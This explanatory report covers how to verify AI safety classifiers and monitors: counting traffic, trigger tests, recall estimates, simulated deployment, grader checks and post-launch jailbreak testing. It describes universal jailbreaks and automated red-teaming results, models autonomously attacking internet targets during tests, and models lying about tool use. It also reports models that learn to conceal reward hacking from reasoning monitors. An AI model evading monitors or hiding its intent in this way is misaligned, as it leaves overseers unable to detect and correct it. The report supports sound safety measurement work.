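The expected number of users is easy to record and would have helped at Anthropic. If the entry for the internal setting had given a number based on the company's own staff, anyone who counted its actual users would have seen the problem.

Security engineers call a replacement protection a compensating control. Anthropic's 2024 plans used the term for vetting partners who need looser safeguards. On the contractor platforms, the vendors' vetting served as a compensating control, though no one had decided that it was good enough.

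Replacement protections matter especially in evaluations, because testers often have to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards off and live internet access. According to ai.rud.is, a model acted on its own against real internet targets in ten of the runs. Turning off the safeguards was reasonable for a capability test, but the testers then needed another way to keep the models away from other people's computers.

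If a vaccine researcher's exemption expires on a Monday morning, the classifier may block a week of legitimate work, so the system should warn the exemption's owner well in advance. Expiry dates are still better than open-ended exemptions, because a researcher who loses access will complain at once, while nobody complains about an exemption that has lasted too long.

Temporary changes also need to trigger an alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal monitoring can be disabled in some simple ways, and thezvi wants a loud warning whenever that happens. The warning has to come from a separate system, so that the same change doesn't disable both. At Anthropic, the setting that stopped the classifiers from blocking also stopped the log that might have revealed the failure.

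### Comparing traffic with the safeguard's own records

Once staff have both lists, they can check them against actual traffic. For each route, they take the number of requests the servers handled in a day, subtract the requests covered by a listed exemption, and compare the result with the number of verdicts in the classifier's log. Accountants similarly compare a company's books with its bank statement. The method works because the two counts come from different systems, so a fault in one is unlikely to alter the other.

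The table shows one day at an imaginary company. The contractor traffic figure is close to the daily average on Anthropic's platforms during the gap, and the other figures are invented.

| Route | Requests handled | Listed exemptions | Classifier verdicts | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | 5,000,000 | 0 | 5,000,000 | 0 |
| API | 8,000,000 | 40,000 | 7,960,000 | 0 |
| Staff tools | 600,000 | 25,000 | 575,000 | 0 |
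| Contractor platforms | 400,000 | 0 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Evaluations | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Staff have to do the comparison route by route. Unexplained requests make up 100% of the contractor row but less than 3% of the company-wide total, and a busy engineer who saw only the total might put them down to lost log entries.

The comparison also requires the classifier to log every verdict, including "harmless". Many teams would rather store only the flagged cases, which takes much less space, but then an empty log might only mean that there was nothing to flag. A log of flagged cases can still give a rough warning that a classifier is off. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 contractor-platform transcripts over eleven months, or about 25 a week. If the live classifiers would have flagged roughly the same ones, their log should have held about 25 entries from those platforms in a typical week, but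 it held none. Red-teaming exercises probably come in bursts, so one empty week might have occurred even with the classifiers running, but an empty month would have been very unlikely.

Some monitors cover only a sample of the traffic by design, so the expected count is a fraction of the total. Anthropic's offline monitors of internal use, for example, cover every response that includes written reasoning from the most common agent tools, 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, and 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. A million requests of that last kind should produce about 2,000 records, and chance alone would rarely change that by more than 100. A count of 1,500 would mean that something had broken. Anthropic also samples 0.02% of all traffic, but it describes this coverage as inconsistent, so staff can't use the count to check that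 monitor. A shortfall could be a fault or normal variation.

Even when the counts match, some failures can go undetected. A classifier might receive every request, correctly label one as dangerous and record the verdict, but the answer still goes out because another program doesn't act on the verdict.

### Sending inputs that must trigger the safeguard

A trigger test finds this kind of fault by using the whole system as a customer would. Antivirus makers have long had an equivalent, a short harmless file that their programs report as if it were a virus, so anyone can check whether the protection is on.

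For an AI model, the team chooses a harmless input that the classifier should block, and an automated account sends it through every route on the list. The team checks whether the answer was blocked, whether the log shows the verdict with the correct route and time, and whether an alert reached the reviewers. If the answer was blocked but the log is empty, the fault is in the logging. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a test like this could have revealed the problem on the first day, because the model's answer would have come back unblocked.

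The test input can be a made-up phrase, such as a string of nonsense words, that the classifier has learned to treat as prohibited. This is safe to send and works on every version. But an engineer might detect the phrase with a simple rule that looks for those exact words, and the test could then pass even after the classifier had stopped working.

An ordinary question that the classifier currently blocks by mistake tests the classifier itself better than a made-up phrase does. At Fable 5's launch, a question about lab results might have worked, but once Anthropic had retrained the classifier, the same question might have gone through and the test would have falsely shown a failure. A team can use both kinds of input and replace the ordinary questions each time it retrains the classifier. It should keep the made-up phrase private, because an outsider could use it to find unprotected routes.

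The test account must also resemble the real users of each route. An engineer's own account may have an exemption, or lack one that the route gives to everyone else. Testing the contractor platforms from a normal customer account would have shown a working classifier. Testers should also confirm that an account is blocked again once its exemption expires.

Monitors that sample traffic need far more tests. If a monitor samples 0.2% of requests, a test input will be sampled once in 500 attempts, on average. The team would have to send about 1,500 copies for a 95% chance that at least one is sampled. It is easier to send the input directly to the monitor and use the traffic counts to check that sampling is working.

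### How often to check

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, has a simple rule for protections that can fail silently. A valve may rust open months before anyone needs to close it, and only a test will reveal this. If such a protection fails at an average rate of λ times a day, and staff check it every T days, it is off for a fraction of the time equal to about

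λT / 2

A failure is equally likely at any point in the T days between two checks, so on average it happens halfway through and lasts T/2 days before the next check finds it. Multiplying this average length by the number of failures per day gives the share of time without protection.

Suppose a company has 20 routes, and the classifier on each one fails silently once every 730 days on average. If staff check every 90 days, each classifier is down for 90 / (2 × 730), or 6.2%, of the time. On average, 1.2 of the 20 routes therefore have no working classifier at any moment. Weekly checks would reduce the downtime to about 0.5%, and daily checks to 0.07%. Since a program can run the counts and the trigger tests every night, there is little reason to check only quarterly.

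The figure of 730 days is invented. A real company would have trouble estimating its own figure because it could count only the failures it has found.

The rule also assumes that failure is equally likely every day, but settings are more likely to break when someone changes them. It is an approximation that works when failures are much less frequent than checks. In the 90-day example, the exact answer is 5.9%.

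The estimate assumes that staff fix each failure as soon as they find it. If repairs take ten days, the classifier is off for roughly another 1.4% of the time. That adds modestly to the 6.2%, but it is 20 times the 0.07% that remains with daily checks, so a company that checks every day should work next on faster repairs.

The check must also catch every kind of failure. Suppose the nightly test misses one failure in ten, and only a yearly review finds the ones it misses. Those missed failures alone would leave the classifier off about 2.5% of the time, no matter how often the test ran, so the company would gain more by improving the test than by running it every hour.

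The average of 1.2 unprotected routes holds even if routes don't fail independently, but it can then be misleading. If all 20 routes depend on one shared setting, the same 6.2% could mean that they are all protected for most of the year and all unprotected for about three weeks. An attacker willing to wait would find that much more useful than one or two unprotected routes in unknown places.

Finally, the rule assumes that the safeguard was working at first. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the classifiers were off from the start. A gap like that lasts until the first check, so it can last up to T days rather than T/2. At about 400,000 exchanges a day, a first check after 90 days would have limited the unprotected traffic to around 36 million exchanges instead of 133 million. A trigger test on the first day would have limited it to 400,000 at most. The company should therefore test every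 route before opening it and again immediately after any change to its settings. Scheduled checks will not cover a route that is missing from the list.

A company's data retention period also limits T. Anthropic could search for misuse by its contractors because it still had their transcripts after eleven months. For its most capable models, it is moving towards keeping data for 30 days, ai.rud.is reports, and some customers have had arrangements under which it keeps nothing. If staff check every 90 days and the company deletes transcripts after 30, they could discover a gap after two months of the affected conversations have been deleted. The time between checks therefore needs to be shorter than the retention period. If the company keeps no transcripts, it can't search past conversations, so it can limit the damage only by checking while the traffic is flowing.

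## Measuring missed cases and false alarms in real use

A classifier that runs on every route still lets some harmful requests through. Its log doesn't show how many, because the classifier marked each of them as harmless. To estimate the number, someone has to review conversations that the classifier passed.

### Reading what the classifier let through

Suppose a company's model handles 10 million conversations in a month. The classifier flags 20,000, and reviewers confirm that 4,000 of those are harmful. Precision is therefore 20%. Recall depends on how many of the 9,980,000 unflagged conversations are also harmful.

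Reviewers can't read all of those, so they draw 100,000 at random and find three harmful ones. If the sample is typical, the full set contains about 300, and

recall = 4,000 / (4,000 + 300) ≈ 93%

This estimate rests on only three harmful conversations, and another random sample from the same month could easily have contained one or six. The usual method for counts of rare events, based on the Poisson distribution, gives a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.8 harmful conversations per 100,000. That means about 60 to 875 missed cases and a recall of roughly 82% to 98%. Larger samples narrow the range slowly. If reviewers read 400,000 conversations and found 12 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 93%, with a range of 88% to 96%. A company should publish the range as well as the estimate, because a fall from 93% in March to 90% in April may be due to chance.

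The calculation also assumes that the sampled cases are independent. Three harmful conversations from one user are weaker evidence about everyone else than three from different users. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) similarly warns that if a model's answers to a repeated prompt are correlated, the estimated failure rate looks more certain than it is. Reviewers should at least check whether the harmful conversations they find came from the same account.

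As with the traffic counts, staff should draw the sample from server records, before the company deletes the transcripts. Reviewers need to apply the same definition of harm to flagged and unflagged conversations. It also helps to mix the two without showing which were flagged, because a reviewer who expects unflagged conversations to be harmless will tend to judge them harmless.

Reading 100,000 conversations at one minute each would take one person about ten months. Staff can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling some conversations more heavily than others. Suppose the classifier gave 100,000 of the unflagged conversations a score just below its threshold. Reviewers read 10,000 of these and find 20 harmful ones, which implies 200 in that group. They read 90,000 of the remaining 9,880,000 and find one, which implies about 110. The total of 310 is close to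 the earlier estimate, but the typical error due to chance falls from about 170 cases to about 120. Most of the remaining error comes from the single case in the larger, lower-scoring group, so reviewers can't skip that group.

Companies already choose some of their evaluation data this way. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. After retraining a classifier, a company should also separately sample the requests that the old version blocked and the new one allows. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, new misses were most likely to be among those requests.

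### When the sample contains no harm at all

If a random sample of *n* unflagged conversations contains no harmful ones, the true rate of harm among unflagged conversations is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, the classifier could still be missing up to about 3 harmful conversations in every 100,000 it leaves unflagged.

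The rule follows from a short calculation. If a share *p* of all conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A higher rate of harm would make a sample with no harmful conversations even less likely.

A clean sample of 100,000 is therefore compatible with up to 300 missed cases in the company's month. With 4,000 confirmed cases, recall would be at least 93%. But if the harm were rarer and the classifier had caught only 40 cases, recall could be as low as 12%. For the rarest and worst harms, a clean sample of this size provides very little information about recall. Even in the original example, staff would need about 740,000 clean conversations to support a claim of 99% recall.

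Small samples provide even weaker evidence. Anthropic's staff read a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts from the contractor platforms and found nothing clearly concerning. By the rule of three, up to about a tenth of the 378 could still have been concerning.

### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Precision depends on how common the harm is as well as on the classifier. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier has 95% recall and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. Among 10 million conversations, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

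In general, if *b* is the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies this formula to the same classifier in different traffic.

| Harmful conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
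| 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

The top row resembles a launch test in which half the prompts are harmful. A developer could accurately report 99.9% precision from that test, but after launch its reviewers could still see a hundred false alarms for every real case.

The company in the first example had a precision of 20%, although its classifier wrongly flagged a slightly larger share of harmless conversations (0.16%). Its flags were more often right because harm was about 43 times as common in its traffic. A fall in precision therefore doesn't prove that a classifier has got worse, since attackers may have left.

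The company would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000, for half of the flags to be real when one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. Adding a second, slower check on the flagged conversations is usually easier. If that check keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers receive about 90 real cases and 100 false ones. The second check also drops five real cases that the first one caught, so the company has to measure recall for the two checks together.

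How much a false alarm matters depends on how the company uses the classifier. If the classifier blocks answers, 10,000 people with ordinary questions get no help. If it only sends conversations to reviewers, reviewing false alarms takes staff time, and a precision of 1% may be acceptable for a harm as serious as a biological weapon. Companies can reasonably choose different thresholds for the two uses.

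### Comparing two ways of finding cases

A company that can't review a large sample can estimate its missed cases by comparing two independent sources of reports. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose monitoring finds 60 incidents in a quarter, users report 40, and 24 incidents appear on both lists. Monitoring found 24 of the 40 that users reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, its own 60 must come from a total of about 100. As a formula,

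total ≈ (60 × 40) / 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different incidents, so about 24 of the estimated 100 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the total could range from roughly 80 to 120. Staff also have to match the lists carefully, because every duplicate they overlook reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the two sources are independent. Monitors and users both tend to catch obvious incidents and miss subtle ones, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose another 50 incidents occurred in a language that the monitor handles badly and whose speakers don't know how to file a report. Neither list would include them, so the estimate would stay at 100 when the true total was 150.

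Blocking can also make the estimate too high. If monitoring blocks an answer, the user never sees it and can't report it, so the overlap shrinks. User reports are nearly useless for deliberate misuse, because someone who obtains instructions for a weapon won't report getting them. For misuse, the second source would have to be something like threat intelligence or a bug bounty.

OpenAI has made a comparison of this type for the monitor that watches its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This shows that the monitor wasn't missing the kind of incident employees report. It could still miss subtler ones, because employees probably report mostly glaring incidents, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

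### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

All these methods measure what has already happened. A company about to release a new model also needs to know what rate of misbehaviour to expect, or it can't tell whether its first month of monitoring results is normal.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method for forecasting these rates at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed information that identified the user, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next answer. Automated graders (language models that judge other models' output) labeled the answers, and the share labeled bad was the forecast. After the release, the researchers checked the forecast by having the same graders label real conversations with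 the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use.

Models often recognise artificial tests and may behave differently in them, which is one reason to use real conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

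The forecasts were good at predicting whether a category of forbidden content would become more or less common from one model to the next. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven (54%). Three of their six errors concerned extremism, where the tests could not detect any change because every model had a perfect score.

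The 92% figure slightly overstates how accurate the method is in practice, because it counts only the larger changes, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, simulation was right 20 times and the existing tests were right 16 times.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of this high correlation comes from the large differences between categories. Sexual content was more than 20 times as common as extremism in GPT-5.4's traffic, and a forecaster who knew only such broad differences would also do fairly well.

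The researchers also compared simulation with a harder baseline, the assumption that nothing will change. Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, they publicly registered the hypothesis that simulation would do better, but the data did not support it. Simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the previous model's rate was hard to beat. Simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories with larger changes. The method therefore looks more useful for warning of change than for refining a stable estimate.

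Williams and colleagues report that they revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later fixed two errors that had made simulation look better than it was. Simulation's advantage over the existing tests is still statistically significant, but after these changes they no longer treat it as a confirmed prediction.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live product. They calculate that a perfect match would have reduced the largest error in any category to about 2.5-fold. A company shouldn't monitor less because of a low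 forecast until it has shown that its simulation matches its product that closely.

The study also left out a lot of traffic. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes Temporary Chats (which aren't saved in a user's history), business accounts, staff, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Someone planning harm has a reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data use, so the excluded conversations may well be worse than the ones in the study. Much of the work in which a model acts on its own, instead of only answering, also happens through the API and Codex.

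Agents are difficult to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model alter live systems is risky. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. Once the imitating model had access to the original code, records of past responses and read-only network services, the simulated sessions became hard to distinguish from real ones. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

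Very rare failures are still hard to detect. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The researchers also searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none in about 700,000 conversations. Under their assumptions, this rules out any new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, but one just below that limit could still occur almost 300 times in 10 million.

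Rates also varied a good deal after release. In the typical category, they varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A company that measures only once, in the week after launch, could easily mistake an unusual rate for the normal one, so it should draw a fresh sample every week or month.

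### What outsiders can measure

Researchers outside a company can't use its private conversations, but they can run the same simulation on public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. They had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's real traffic.

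Rates predicted from the old conversations had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in real use. But the margin of error was wide, with 95% of predictions falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. A prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 might mean about one case or 110. Outsiders could use such predictions to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a company had met a precise target.

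WildChat was much weaker for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting whether work was finished. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories, probably because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting. The comparison used ordinary ChatGPT traffic as the standard, so WildChat's value for judging coding agents is unknown.

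Williams and colleagues also tested whether they could use WildChat to predict which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in a given category. The predictions were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is too low for a regulator to base a decision on.

Outsiders also need the company's help to find out how far off their estimates are. Sheahan and Carroll could measure WildChat's errors only because they had OpenAI's private data, and nobody has published the same check for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll encourage AI companies to compare open collections of conversations with their private traffic and to help build newer collections that include agents. The request is modest because a company would need to publish only the rates, not the conversations.

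### Checking the graders

Nearly every number in these studies came from an automated grader. A company that uses one to read its sample of 100,000 conversations has the same problem with the grader, which also misses cases and raises false alarms.

Base rates make the false alarms especially troublesome. If three conversations in the sample are harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will report about 103. Someone who took that number at face value would estimate 10,000 missed cases in the month instead of 300. In principle, staff can correct for this with

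true rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *q* is the share that the grader flags, *f* is its false-alarm rate and *s* is its recall. In practice, *q* and *f* are almost equal here (103 and 100 per 100,000), so a tiny mistake in *f* ruins the answer. It is safer to have people read all 103 flagged conversations, which takes an afternoon.

Reviewing the conversations the grader flagged doesn't show which harmful ones it missed. If it catches only two-thirds of harmful conversations, finding three suggests there were actually four or five. The estimate of missed cases then rises from 300 to 450, and the classifier's recall falls from 93% to 90%. To measure the grader's recall, staff give it conversations that people have already labelled. These should include disguised requests written by red-teamers, because a set containing only cases that the company's own systems caught will make those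 systems look better than they are.

Another check is to run a second grader and compare the results. Sheahan and Carroll asked an OpenAI model to judge answers from 15 models made by four companies, and acknowledged that it might favour other OpenAI models by "marking its own homework". With an older OpenAI model, o3, as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order, so the ranking depended little on which of the two judges they used. But o3 could share any bias towards OpenAI models, so a judge from another company would have been a stronger test.

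Staff also have to use the same grader when they compare two periods. OpenAI changed its graders after releasing GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's older test results before comparing them with those of later models. Otherwise, readers might have thought a model was worse when the grader was only stricter.

However, keeping the same grader can hide what that grader misses. In the simulation study, the same graders produced both the forecasts and the real rates. If they overlooked a subtle kind of deception both times, the two numbers would still have agreed. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore evidence that the simulation resembled real use, but not that the graders caught everything.

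Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. A model that presents a guess as a fact may have stated its uncertainty there. Outsiders usually can't see this reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their grader, the average error grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold for misaligned behaviour but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. Even a company that can see the reasoning has to consider whether it is still an accurate record of the model's thinking.

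### When a falling count is bad news

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, a form of "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by the words in its reasoning would have wrongly thought its behaviour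 was improving.

A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would have had a recall of 89% at the start and 64% at the end. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the signs of hacking in the solutions changed in proportion to the true number. By the end there would be 1,260 hacks, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459. The number the monitor caught would have fallen from 888 to about 801.

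The penalty is the most likely cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. This evidence comes from one small run, but it agrees with an earlier experiment. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

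Google reports that it avoids "training directly against our monitors" to keep the reasoning useful, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. thezvi thinks indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor. The policy is still sensible, because a measurement used as a training target is no longer an independent check.

The same confusion can arise with any safeguard, even when no penalty is involved. The number of cases a monitor catches is the number of harmful cases multiplied by its recall, so the count falls if either of them does. Suppose the company in the first example confirms only 2,000 harmful conversations the next month, half as many as before. If a new random sample of 100,000 unflagged conversations again contains three harmful ones, the total number of harmful conversations has fallen from about 4,300 to about 2,300. But if the sample contains 20, the classifier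 has missed about 2,000 harmful conversations, so the total is still close to 4,000 and recall has dropped from 93% to 50%.

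## Testing safeguards again after launch

Random samples of traffic mostly measure how a classifier handles users who aren't trying to beat it. If one attacker uses a working jailbreak in 50 of the month's 10 million conversations, reviewers who read a random 100,000 have only a 39% chance of seeing any of the 50. Seeing one would raise their estimate of missed cases from 300 to 400 and lower estimated recall from 93% to 91%. The estimate also covers only that month's attackers. If someone posts a jailbreak online the following week and hundreds of people copy it, recall can fall sharply even if the classifier hasn't changed.

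A company therefore also has to keep attacking its own safeguards after launch. These attacks measure how much effort a capable person or program needs to get through, but not how often anyone succeeds in real use, so the company still needs the samples.

### Five ways to test

Besides expert red-teaming and bug bounties, a company can use automated red-teaming, in which an AI model plays the attacker. A regression test reruns saved attacks after each change, and a replay feeds records from a real incident to the current monitors.

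| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | How long skilled people with good access need to beat the safeguards | Whether the result holds after the next update |
| Bug bounty | Whether outsiders with their own ideas can beat a safeguard in live use | That no weakness exists, because the best attackers may not take part |
| Automated red-teaming | How each new version stands up to the same fast, large search | Weaknesses of a kind the attacking program never tries |
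| Regression test | Whether a change has reopened a known weakness | Anything about attacks outside the collection |
| Replay | Whether today's monitors would have raised an alert, and how soon | Whether they would catch a different incident |

### Anthropic's public challenge

Before launching its first biological classifiers in May 2025, Anthropic tested earlier versions in a public challenge, described in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Participants tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight. It scored each answer against a list of details that an unprotected model usually gave, and told participants their scores.

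Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, they spent at least three more hours on the last one. The classifiers seriously hindered anyone who wanted sustained help, but hundreds of people got at least one answer. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

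Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but the evidence is mixed. On the first question, successful jailbroken answers averaged 4.2 points, compared with 6.8 for an unprotected model. However, Anthropic noted that participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so they had no reason to seek a fuller answer. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unprotected ones, 4.8 to 4.4.

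The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question, and a real attacker would have to do without it. But Anthropic's deployed classifiers were smaller than the ones in the challenge and could not block as many harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

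Anthropic concluded that it had met its own standard, which it interpreted as putting "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. It published a testable forecast, though it set no numerical target. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10–20% of days, which would still allow up to 73 days a year. The company could let readers check this by publishing the dates when each jailbreak became public and when its fix went live.

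### How long experts need

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts took about 40 times as long to find one in the newer system. They still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

Strong protection in biology doesn't carry over to other subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the improvements to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. A company that publishes one figure for all its safeguards may well have measured its best-defended subject,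 so readers have reason to ask for a figure for each subject.

In spring 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

These six hours aren't comparable with the 50 in Anthropic's challenge, because the subjects, the testers and probably their access were different. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased prototypes and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that testers could probe the others separately. With this access, which ordinary attackers don't have, experts can find a weak layer while other layers still block the attacks it misses. A public bounty can rarely do this. But the access also means the experts' hours are best compared with the same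 team's hours on an earlier model.

### Automated attackers and the value of a bounty

Human testers struggle to keep up with changes to classifiers. During its 2026 bounties, Anthropic replaced its biological classifier about every seven weeks, but people needed weeks to months to produce their best attacks. The company may therefore be about to replace a version by the time people have tested it thoroughly.

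In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with those bounties. The system attacked the same three generations of classifier on the same eight questions, for a total of 24 pairs of question and classifier. Within 24 to 48 hours, it beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other.

This result shows that a quiet bounty is much weaker evidence of safety than a company might have assumed. In 23 of the 24 pairs, a better attack existed that no participant had submitted, so the best submission after three months is not a reliable estimate of what an attacker could achieve. A bounty can prove that a classifier is at least as weak as the best submission shows, but the classifier may be considerably weaker.

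A bounty can also produce few reports because it pays too little. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000, which it calculated as $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. It planned to track the number of active testers and any black-market sales, since people may sell their discoveries elsewhere. A company that cites its bounty as evidence that its safeguards work should publish how many people took part and roughly how long they worked.

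The comparison warrants caution. The eight questions cover one field, and successive classifiers probably share weaknesses, so the 24 pairs aren't independent trials. Anthropic has promised a fuller account but has not yet explained how much information its system had about the classifiers or how much computing power it used, so outsiders can't estimate how fast a real attacker with similar tools would be. Higher scores also don't prove that the program found every weakness people found. Bounties are still worth running, especially on subjects and access routes that the program doesn't cover.

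Attackers can use automation too. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safety claim with a threshold in hours of human work now needs a second one for computing cost.

Automation makes it practical to measure what happens when an attacker keeps trying. In one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model passes only if it resists every attack in a series, which is much harder than resisting most of them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Classifiers and other safeguards around the model should reduce that chance, but the system card's jailbreak tests don't include them.

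### Retesting after a change or a repair

A company can save every attack it learns about and automatically rerun them all whenever someone changes a classifier, a model or a setting. OpenAI tested Astra this way against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Anthropic did an early version of this in 2025, before releasing a new classifier. The new classifier blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from a previous bounty, compared with 93.1% for an older classifier.

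Scores on a fixed collection of attacks can rise without any improvement against new ones, because developers train their safeguards on the same examples. To avoid this, OpenAI used an attacker model that it had kept out of training to generate half the prompts in each of Astra's fixed tests. It cautioned that its older models score badly on these tests partly because the prompts were designed to defeat those models.

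The collection of tests should grow from real use as well as from testers' ideas. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests before restoring access.

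A repaired safeguard needs to be tested again. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government restricted access to it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic adds that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This evidence is broader but comes without published figures. The rise in false alarms is a reason to include harmless requests in every regression test.

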